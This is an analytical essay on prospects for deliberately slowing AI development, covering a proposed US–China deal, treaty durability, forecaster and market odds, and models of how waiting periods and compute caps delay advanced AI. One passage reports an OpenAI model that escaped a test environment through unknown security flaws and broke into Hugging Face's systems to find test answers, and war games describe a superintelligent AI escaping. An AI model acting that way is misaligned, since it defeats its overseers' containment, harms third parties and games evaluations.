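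Kokotajlo's preferred example is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than a treaty. The two countries were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and then their officials planned a war together while still spying on each other. He expects cooperation on AI to look like this, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The alliance is a good example of how quickly governments can change course, but it took an invasion to bring the two together, and the alliance ended soon after the victory.

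### Why each government might agree or refuse

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI and probably believe that time is on their side. As long as both are true, he does not expect them to want a deal. They might change their minds after more accidents, or if they conclude that America's larger supply of chips will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. He thinks American leaders have their own reasons to want a deal, including the danger that a company or a president could use superintelligence to take over the country, and the danger that a frightened rival could start a war to prevent American dominance.

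Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because everyone can read the research, but keeps its lead in computing power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that there may be no terms that both the United States and China would accept. Access to American research would attract Beijing but might be unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. The nuclear case gives this objection some support, since the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) lists reluctance to be "formally locked into an inferior position" among China's reasons to resist limits on its arsenal.

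Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can add and remove concessions until both sides accept. But Plan A also caps the number of robots, and *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on the numbers each country already has.

Another critic doubts that China will feel it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. One of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more. The side that is behind usually wants a deal more, so news about the race tends to make one government keener and the other less keen.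 The best chance of agreement may therefore come when neither is confident of winning. News about a danger to both countries does not divide them in this way.

Domestic politics could also block a deal. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Friedman adds that an American president can't simply reorganise the industry. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, owners can go to court, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. The Chinese government can direct companies more easily, but it is poorly suited to open audits and honest disclosure of work with military uses.

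The record of official talks is thin. At the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the dialogue made no meaningful progress. These aims suggest a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would relax its controls in return for Chinese commitments. But more chips for China would also shrink the American lead, so the trade faces Friedman's problem.

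The US and Chinese presidents promised that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* treats this as a striking step after years of each side assuming the worst of the other. The promise is a precedent for agreeing on a shared danger, but neither country had to give up much to make it.

### Whether each side could check the other

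Verification is where an AI agreement looks most promising compared with one on biological weapons. A biologist can work in an ordinary building, while training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. In the Plan A interview, 80,000 Hours put the initial cost of monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% on the cost of each new data centre. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a rule written now can hold because AI still has few important actors, whereas American tariffs and export controls came after companies had built the links those measures were meant to break.

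Much of the equipment needed to verify an agreement does not exist yet. Friedman says the scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although by its own assessment core work on inspections, secure reporting and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made a deal harder, partly because China may not know where all its smuggled chips are and so couldn't prove that it had declared them.

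*What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that even with good equipment, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the figures is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but no instrument gives so clear a signal that an AI is about to become dangerous, so governments would have to depend on experts who often disagree.

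Inspection also gets harder as chips and algorithms improve, because a dangerous model that needs a huge data centre today may later need only a university's computers. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason not to let the slowdown last for many decades. It also makes an agreement less practical the longer governments wait, even if they become more willing to sign.

### Incidents and politics in 2026

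People who give an agreement a reasonable chance often expect a warning shot, a serious AI-caused incident short of disaster that changes what the public or governments will accept. In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown security flaws to escape from a test environment. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, to look for the answers to its test. He thinks more incidents like this could make Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously.

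He also cited the Trump administration's change of direction. The administration had opposed nearly all AI regulation, but after Anthropic's powerful Mythos model appeared, it used export controls to stop the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, because officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, makes the same argument, noting that this response would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. These events are good evidence that the American government can act quickly. They are much weaker evidence that a treaty is likely, because a government may restrict a model to protect its lead over other countries.

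Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also planned to discuss AI in Beijing, and commentators disagreed about what the talks could achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supported the talks but rated China's willingness to make and keep firm safety commitments as low. The R Street Institute wanted the talks to address crisis management without setting enforceable limits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* was more hopeful, arguing that Trump likes bilateral deals and treats relations with Beijing as a series of transactions. All three positions are compatible with a modest agreement on communication, which would not delay transformative AI.

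The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research. Players representing the United States and China agree to a drastic shutdown in a fair number of games, though not most, and usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped. The public is often angry in these games but rarely achieves much.

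The games are weak evidence about how likely an agreement is, because the organisers choose the starting point and the players are not heads of government. They are more useful as a warning about timing, since a treaty can delay transformative AI only if it is signed before the technology arrives. A forecaster who expects governments to act only after a severe shock therefore also needs to consider whether the shock would come early enough.

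Public opinion could make governments act earlier. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that politicians are not yet taking AI very seriously, but that views are changing so fast that today's opinions are a poor guide to next year's. The scenario relies on AI being the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election.

A slowdown might also begin without a treaty, so a forecaster who counts only signed treaties could miss it. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same. He considers this more plausible and more persuasive, since Washington would already have made a sacrifice. He also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which build on American progress.

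### How long an agreement would last

An agreement that collapses after two years delays AI much less than one that lasts for twenty. According to Friedman, the authors of Plan A estimate a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That leaves a 52% chance that it stays in good order. If the danger is the same every year, the hazard rate *h* follows from the formula for yearly chances:

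(1 − *h*)^10 = 0.52, so *h* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) = 6.3%

If the deal has about a 6% chance of ending each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting five years and a 27% chance of lasting twenty. It has a 49% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, the period in the scenario.

The risk of breakdown would probably vary from year to year. In about two of the war games that began with a Plan A deal, a new administration took office, removed the limits and raced to superintelligence. A ten-year deal starting in 2029 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. If all the risk came from these two elections, a 28% chance of breakdown at each would produce the same 48% overall. A forecaster using the steady rate would then overestimate the risk in the first three years and underestimate it just after an election.

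Past treaties give a rough check on the 6% estimate. Astral Codex Ten mentions two that broke down. The START treaties on nuclear arms, counted as a single agreement, ran from 1994 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Iran nuclear deal ran from January 2016 until the United States left in May 2018. That makes two breakdowns in about 30.5 years, or 6.6% a year, which is close to the estimate.

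But these two examples are on the list because they failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol are all still in force after a combined 146 years. Including them lowers the rate to 1.1% a year, or 11% over ten years. Whether that is more realistic depends on what counts as "seriously impaired". The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, never collapsed, but one of its most important members was violating it from the beginning.

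Disputes are one likely cause of breakdown. Nuclear treaties often set up bodies to deal with them, and the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* gives New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission as an example. Plan A has nothing similar. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without a procedure for settling disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought the loose version was clearly better than no deal.

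Critics also object to the threat to destroy data centres, which is meant to make cheating pointless. Friedman thinks the threat could instead tempt a government to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm, because the data centres are valuable and can't survive an attack. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even gain from destroying both sides' computers.

The deal may well become stronger if it survives its first years. Kokotajlo argues that leaving becomes more expensive as each economy comes to rely on the data centres it would lose. The scenario also has reliable lie detectors for humans and AIs by 2037, which would make secret projects much harder to run. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives about a 70% chance that the detectors would arrive in time.

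A stricter agreement may not last as long. The authors think a complete shutdown of frontier AI could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, because it would produce less of the economic growth that keeps voters and governments satisfied. But allowing more growth carries its own risk. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A stops progress in software while computing power keeps building up, so if the agreement broke down, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than one today.

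### The politics that the scenario assumes

The 48% applies only if the deal begins. If a forecaster gave the deal a 10% chance of beginning, the chance of it beginning and then lasting ten years in good order would be about 5%. Plan A does not use its story to estimate the chance that the deal begins, because the story assumes that American leaders make good decisions. The other countries in the story are meant to behave as they would in reality.

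Friedman considers this the central flaw. He argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change that the policy needs. He also objects to the idea that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the danger, because they might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, made a similar complaint and asked what would happen to Taiwan.

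*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees with Krier that events will never follow the plan exactly, and compares it to the plans for the Normandy landings, which soon diverged from reality but were still necessary. It again calls China's present position terrible and expects the country's leaders to realise this as American AI improves. Plan A has been presented from the start as a recommendation, not a prediction.

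That is a fair defence of the plan as advice, but it does not answer Friedman's point about China. A government can know that it is behind and still dislike the terms it is offered. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely, and according to the interview, the authors put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

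## What panels, markets and forecasters say about a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's odds of 5–20% are for one ambitious deal between governments. Other forecasters have estimated the chances of milder measures, such as a treaty that only monitors AI or a pause at a single company. In December 2026 a panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowdown of any kind would delay TED-AI, the level of top human experts, by a year or more.

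### The Swift Centre panel

The forecasters came from the Swift Centre, which assembles panels of experienced forecasters for outside clients. Macroscopic Ventures, which funds work on AI risk, commissioned the forecasts. Oscar published them on its behalf on 8 December in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

For delays of at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, the panel estimated the chance that pacing mandated by the US government would cause the delay, and the chance that any deliberate pacing would, including voluntary steps by companies. The 19% is the panel's pooled forecast for a delay of at least 12 months from any deliberate pacing. It excludes delays from wars, pandemics and technical limits, because those delays would not be deliberate.

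Shorter delays are much more likely. When Oscar interpolated between the pooled answers, the median delay was about four months and the mean about eight. The median implies that pacing will probably cause a delay of at least a month, but probably not one of six months. The mean is higher because of a minority of very long delays. If, for illustration, the shorter half of the delays averaged two months and those between four months and a year averaged seven, the remaining 19% would have to average about 25 months and would account for 60% of the expected delay.

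Some forecasters thought that voluntary measures might already have guaranteed a one-month slowdown. The clearest example of such a measure is from Anthropic, whose chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Nobody knows how much such measures together slow the whole field.

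Four of the eight forecasters put the chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least one month at 25–30%, and the other four put it at 55–70%. A simple average would fall between 40% and 50%, where none of the individual forecasts lie. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest, which leaves the government less time to act.

Disagreement about when TED-AI will arrive is enough to produce a gap of this size. In an invented example, two forecasters agree that there is a 2.5% chance each month that the government imposes pacing strict enough to matter. One expects TED-AI in 12 months and the other in 36. The first therefore puts the chance of such pacing before TED-AI at 1 − 0.975^12, or 26%, and the second at 1 − 0.975^36, or 60%. Each answer falls within the range of one of the two groups.

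Oscar expects short timelines to make a slowdown less likely overall, because the lack of time to arrange one would matter more than the alarm that very fast progress could cause. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence without a slowdown may be early 2028, and recommends pressing the companies to slow down or pause within 6 to 12 months without waiting for a government.

The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplied by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, those estimates give a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and how likely the two countries were to make a deal.

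In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a one-year American pause would use up the whole lead. A forecaster who expects the United States to resume once China catches up will think a second year unlikely. Another might think it more likely, reasoning that a delay could hardly reach one year without a deal with China, and that a deal would remove the main reason to hurry.

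The panel also thought a long delay would probably need government action. One or two companies might slow down by choice, but persuading everyone near the frontier is harder. Governments would be more likely to step in after an AI-caused catastrophe. Within the United States, the forecasters thought the states were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI development, but less able to cause a major delay. A federal slowdown would need either the president's support or a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress to override a veto.

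Oscar advises readers not to defer to the panel completely, but he thinks its forecasts are important because generalist forecasters are usually good at near-term predictions. He also suggests that the panel may have underrated the chance that a short pause gives people time to organise and pass a law for a longer one. If so, the voluntary delays of late 2026 matter more than their length suggests.

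### Treaties on Metaculus

Since March 2024, Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has asked how likely the US and China are to both belong to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). In October 2024 the forecasts were 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. By mid-2025 they were 19%, 30% and 40%. Later that year the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 had fallen to 16% and 25%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions.

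Metaculus forecasters gave much higher probabilities on a nearly identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. In December 2024 they put the chance that the two countries would have signed such a treaty at 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035 and 70% by 2040. By the second half of 2025 those figures had dropped to 26%, 40% and 50%.

Signing a treaty is easier than becoming party to it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. But the figures from late 2024 imply that if the two countries signed an AI treaty by 2040, there would be an almost even chance that at least one had still not become party to it. That failure rate seems high. The groups were also small, with only 19 forecasters on the signing question in a January 2025 Metaculus snapshot. The difference between the forecasts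 may therefore come from who answered as much as from how the questions were worded.

The latest figures also imply that the annual chance of a treaty falls after 2030. A 16% chance by 2030 is about 4% a year, while reaching 25% by 2035 requires only about 2% a year after that. One would expect the annual chance to rise if governments become more willing to act as AI improves. The fall may reflect forecasters' uncertainty about whether the two governments are willing to sign at all, since several years without a treaty would suggest that they are not. Some forecasters may also expect transformative AI by the early 2030s, after which a treaty would be too late to delay it.

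All of these forecasts were made before the incidents of 2026, including an OpenAI model's break-in to another company's systems and the American restrictions on Claude. They show what a few dozen people believed when a US–China agreement seemed more remote than it does now.

Forecasters are more doubtful about a specific ban. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) is about autonomous weapons. In 2025, 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign before 2031, even though the question does not require China to sign. The general question allows "any" treaty, including a very weak one, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

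### The 2023 workshop

The doubts about a treaty are not new. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. Soon afterwards the institute and Metaculus brought together about 20 experts and professional forecasters for two days. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, the experts identified developments that could lead to each, and small teams then forecast the policies that might make a difference. Their median answers included:

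- a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs
- a 15% chance of restrictions on computing capacity by 2027
- a 15% chance of compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026
- a 7% chance that by 2028 chips would have to carry software that tracks their use
- a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly promise to limit development or deployment before 2027.

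On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or a different group of forecasters could easily change them.

One of these policies came about six months after the workshop, in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies kept training larger models throughout, so a forecaster could have predicted the rule correctly without learning anything about a slowdown.

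The participants also gave American limits on training compute by 2025 a 10% chance without a "moderate" AI catastrophe and a 30% chance with one, so they thought that even after such a warning shot there would more likely than not be no such limits. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was broad, covering any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express public concern. The participants thought there was an 80% chance of one by 2030. Three years later, the Swift Centre panel also expected governments to act after a disaster.

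### What the odds of Plan A cover

In their introduction to 80,000 Hours' July interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) apply the 5–20% estimate to Plan A "or something like it". They give no deadline. They also do not define how similar a deal would have to be, so readers could disagree about whether a treaty with weaker inspections or a lower ceiling on AI would count.

The launch post for *AI 2040* calls adoption "plausible enough to aim for", which is compatible with either end of the 5–20% range. If that range is the chance that the deal begins, the chance that it begins and then keeps working properly for ten years is about 3–10%.

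The Swift Centre panel's forecast is another check on the range. A deal like Plan A would delay TED-AI by several years if governments made it in time, so it would count towards the panel's 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. That figure also includes delays from American law or from companies acting on their own. At 5%, Plan A would account for about a quarter of the panel's figure, while at 20% it would exceed the whole figure. Anyone who accepts the 19% therefore has to put Plan A well below the top of the range, or assume that many such deals would come too late to delay TED-AI.

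### Bets on a company's pause

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down their work. On 10 October Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. A share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors to take the price seriously because the traders had money at risk.

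The delay that Anthropic announced ran from November to January, so it missed the market's deadline. The bet should therefore have resolved "no", unless the rules counted a decision that the company had made in October but not yet announced. A "no" would not show that 40% was a bad estimate, since a 40% chance means that "no" is the more likely outcome.

Even with a later deadline, traders could have disputed the result, because "pauses AI training" could mean delaying one model, as Anthropic did, or stopping all training. StanislavKrym's headline calls the event a pause, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls it a delay.

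Two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, show how much such details matter. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied from Metaculus, required at least one of the three companies to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons and for any length of time. Its price in 2025 was 12%. *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had a deadline of January 2027 and could also be met by a halt to specific models or a delayed product. Its price in 2026 was 25%. Anthropic's six-week delay seems to meet the second question's terms, if the company counts as large enough. Hardly anyone had traded in that market, so the 25% is little more than one or two people's opinion.

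Traders also bet on government action against particular models. In July 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model during the year, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. They had traded only about $10,000. The question concerned the use of a finished model, so Anthropic could have lost customers and still continued to develop its successor.

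### Comparing the estimates

The table orders the questions from the strongest constraint to the weakest, based on the mildest event that would count as a "yes". A question about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI therefore ranks as a question about a monitoring treaty.

| What would have to happen | Chance | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China adopt Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | AI Futures Project, in Rodriguez and Cox, July 2026 |
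| Any deliberate pacing delays TED-AI by a year or more | 19% | Swift Centre panel, in Oscar, December 2026 |
| US government pacing delays TED-AI by a month or more | 25–30% (four forecasters), 55–70% (four others) | Swift Centre panel, in Oscar, December 2026 |
| Restrictions on computing capacity begin by 2027 | 15% | Workshop, in Metaculus, 2023 |
| A leading company pauses all training above some size before 2026 | 12% | Manifold, 2025 |
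| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | Polymarket, in 24/7 Wall St., October 2026 |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly promise limits before 2027 | 50% | Workshop, in Metaculus, 2023 |
| A large technology company pauses or limits some AI work before 2027 | 25% | Manifold, 2026 |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI by 2030 | 16% | Metaculus, second half of 2025 |
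| The US and China sign such a treaty by 2030 | 26% | Metaculus, second half of 2025 |
| The US and China sign a treaty on openness about training runs by 2030 | 16% | Workshop, in Metaculus, 2023 |
| The US government removes another Anthropic model from public use in 2026 | 31% | Polymarket, in Orrery, July 2026 |

The chances don't rise steadily down the table, even though weaker constraints ought to be more likely. Deadlines explain some of the irregularity. In early December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026 at 1%. Congress had only 26 days left to pass one, so the figure is no use for estimating the chance over the next five years.

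The chance of a treaty is also different from the chance of a delay, even when forecasters give both the same number. In mid-2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 19% chance of a treaty by 2030, and the Swift Centre panel later gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. But the two countries could join a monitoring treaty that doesn't slow AI, and other causes could delay TED-AI by a year. If a treaty had a 19% chance of existing, and a 25% chance of causing a year's delay if it did, treaties would account for about 5 percentage points of the panel's 19%. The other 14 would have to come from American law, company decisions and informal deals.

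A pause at one company is even less like a national slowdown. If Anthropic paused and its rivals continued, TED-AI would be delayed only if Anthropic would otherwise have built it first, and then only by as much as its rivals were behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A one-company pause lasting years could therefore delay TED-AI by much less, unless it led the others to slow down too.

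The panel's forecasts are also harder to check than the treaty questions, because nobody can observe when TED-AI would have arrived without pacing. Suppose TED-AI arrives in June 2029 after two years of new rules and voluntary pauses. One expert might conclude that it would otherwise have come in March 2028, a delay of 15 months. Another might say December 2028, a delay of six months. The first would mark the forecast of a year's delay as correct and the second would mark it as wrong, and no later event could show which expert was right.

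Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how the result would change the risk of a stock market crash. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and Alexander thinks the next task is to find out how far that success carries over to other kinds of question. The same uncertainty applies to human panels, because forecasters can build a track record on whether governments sign treaties, but no comparable record exists for how many months a policy delayed AI.

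The baseline without pacing is itself unclear. According to Oscar, the AI Futures Project's November dates assume no more pacing than in the recent past, so they already include any delay companies had recently been accepting for safety. A forecaster who thinks one month of delay is already certain might be counting some of that same delay. This overlap hardly matters for a two-year delay, but it could change the answer for a one-month delay.

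## How much delay a slowdown would cause

Stopping one part of AI development for a month seldom delays AI by exactly a month, because researchers carry on with other work and companies keep installing chips. Forecasters can estimate the delay by simulating AI development with and without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project has done this for several measures and estimates that the steps Anthropic announced in November 2026 would delay AI by days or weeks, while a deep cut in the computing power used for research would delay it by about a year.

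### What Amodei proposed

In the November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
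- Government and industry pace the frontier.

The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and may lengthen it over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company is also delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks, and will extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

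Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei wants any federal law to leave the states free to go further. Under such a law, a state could impose a longer delay than Congress does.

### From a measure to a delay

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves because companies train it with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Finding those methods takes compute for experiments and labour from people and AIs. As AI gets better, it does more of the labour, so progress speeds up.

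A slowdown has to change one of the inputs to AI progress. A compute cap leaves less for training and experiments, while a waiting period forces researchers to use older AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add that a safeguard, such as a rule against AI that reasons in a form people can't read, can also make developers use their inputs less efficiently.

The forecasters then compare when AI reaches each milestone with and without the measure. The delay depends on quantities that nobody knows well, so they report the median of a wide range of possible delays.

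The economist Li Gan has built a simpler model, using some of the AI Futures Project's figures, that shows the arithmetic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives the speed of progress as:

speed = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is a company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable. φ(*F*) is how productive research is when AI has reached ability *F*. At full speed *x* is 50%, and getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months.

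Because of the square root, halving *x* reduces the speed to 71% of what it was. If compute stayed constant, 18 months would become 25.5. But it keeps growing, so the work takes 22.1 months and the delay is only 4.1. Every path to TED-AI has to pass through the same levels of ability, so φ cancels out, and for any constant share the time in months is:

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% / *x*))

| Share of compute for capabilities research | Months to TED-AI | Delay in months |
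|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 0 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 |
| 7.7% | 30 | 12 |
| 0.06% | 69 | 51 |

The last two shares come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies the same model to competing companies. A company that cut its research compute by more than 99% would still reach TED-AI in under six years if its total compute kept doubling every six months.

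The delay also depends on how long this stretch would have taken without a slowdown. The same paper lists the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for it. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, and the duration they give a 10% chance of exceeding ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In Gan's model, halving the research share adds 2.7 months if the stretch would otherwise have taken nine months, and 5.4 months if it would have taken three years.

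### Waiting periods

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay SAR and TED-AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
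|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of results fit together well, but they come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other independently.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control and counts a 14-day wait for each, for a total delay of 84 days. This assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half as large because it accounts for research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one.

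In an invented example, each new model makes research 50% faster than the last one did, and developing the next model takes 100 days with the newest model available. If researchers have to wait 60 days for access to the newest model, they get only 40 days' worth of work done in that time with the older one. They need another 60 days to finish, so the next model arrives 20 days late. Each later generation adds another 20 days. After six generations the delay is 120 days, which is twice the length of one wait but only a third of the 360 days that the six waits add up to.

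Later milestones are delayed more because these losses add up and because AI does more of the research as it improves. Once a new generation takes less than 60 days to develop, researchers are always working with a model at least one generation old.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of self-improving technology. If each improvement speeds up research immediately and by enough, the technology level becomes infinite at a finite date. Any delay *D* between finding an improvement and using it prevents this. In the long run, the logarithm of the technology level grows by a constant factor in each period of length *D*, so doubling *D* doubles the time this growth takes. A waiting period can therefore have little effect at first but slow the last stages considerably.

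Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumes that the 60–90 day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps would eventually trigger a new one.

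Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier hoped for from pacing. Anthropic's delay of its pretraining run gains even less time. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the company is still doing research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

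### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean would limit the share of compute a company devotes to capabilities research. In their example, a company that now uses 66% of its compute this way cuts the share to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 66% to 15%, if the company would otherwise take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Larsen and Dean's cap could start before the Automated Coder arrives, so it would have more time to slow progress.

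The Swift Centre panel gave a one-year delay a 19% chance, and of the measures modelled here, only this cap comes close to causing one that long. The panel's figure therefore depends heavily on whether governments or companies cut research compute or settle for waiting periods.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project rate compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term, and they would ideally use both. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar AI above a fixed level of ability from AI research.

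Some evidence suggests that caps would cause less delay than these models predict. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on calculations or hardware, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But researchers often have to try many ideas to find one that works, and a company with enough compute for any one of these experiments may not have enough for hundreds. A limit on total research compute could therefore slow progress even if every successful experiment was small.

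### Progress stored up during a pause

A company that stops research but keeps buying chips can work faster when it resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same growth in compute as Gan, finds that a company starting a year late could repeat the original research path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would go much faster.

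In Gan's model, stopping capabilities research completely for the first 12 months delays TED-AI by only 5.2 months. A year-long stop that begins three months before TED-AI would have arrived delays it by 10.6 months, because little work is left to speed up. Temporary caps lose much of their effect in the same way. If the cut from 66% to 15% lasted only for the first year, it would delay TED-AI by about three months instead of nine.

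Companies can also develop better methods while a waiting period blocks training, then use them as soon as it ends. Partly for this reason, Annawang would let companies keep training a model during its waiting period.

### Other companies and China

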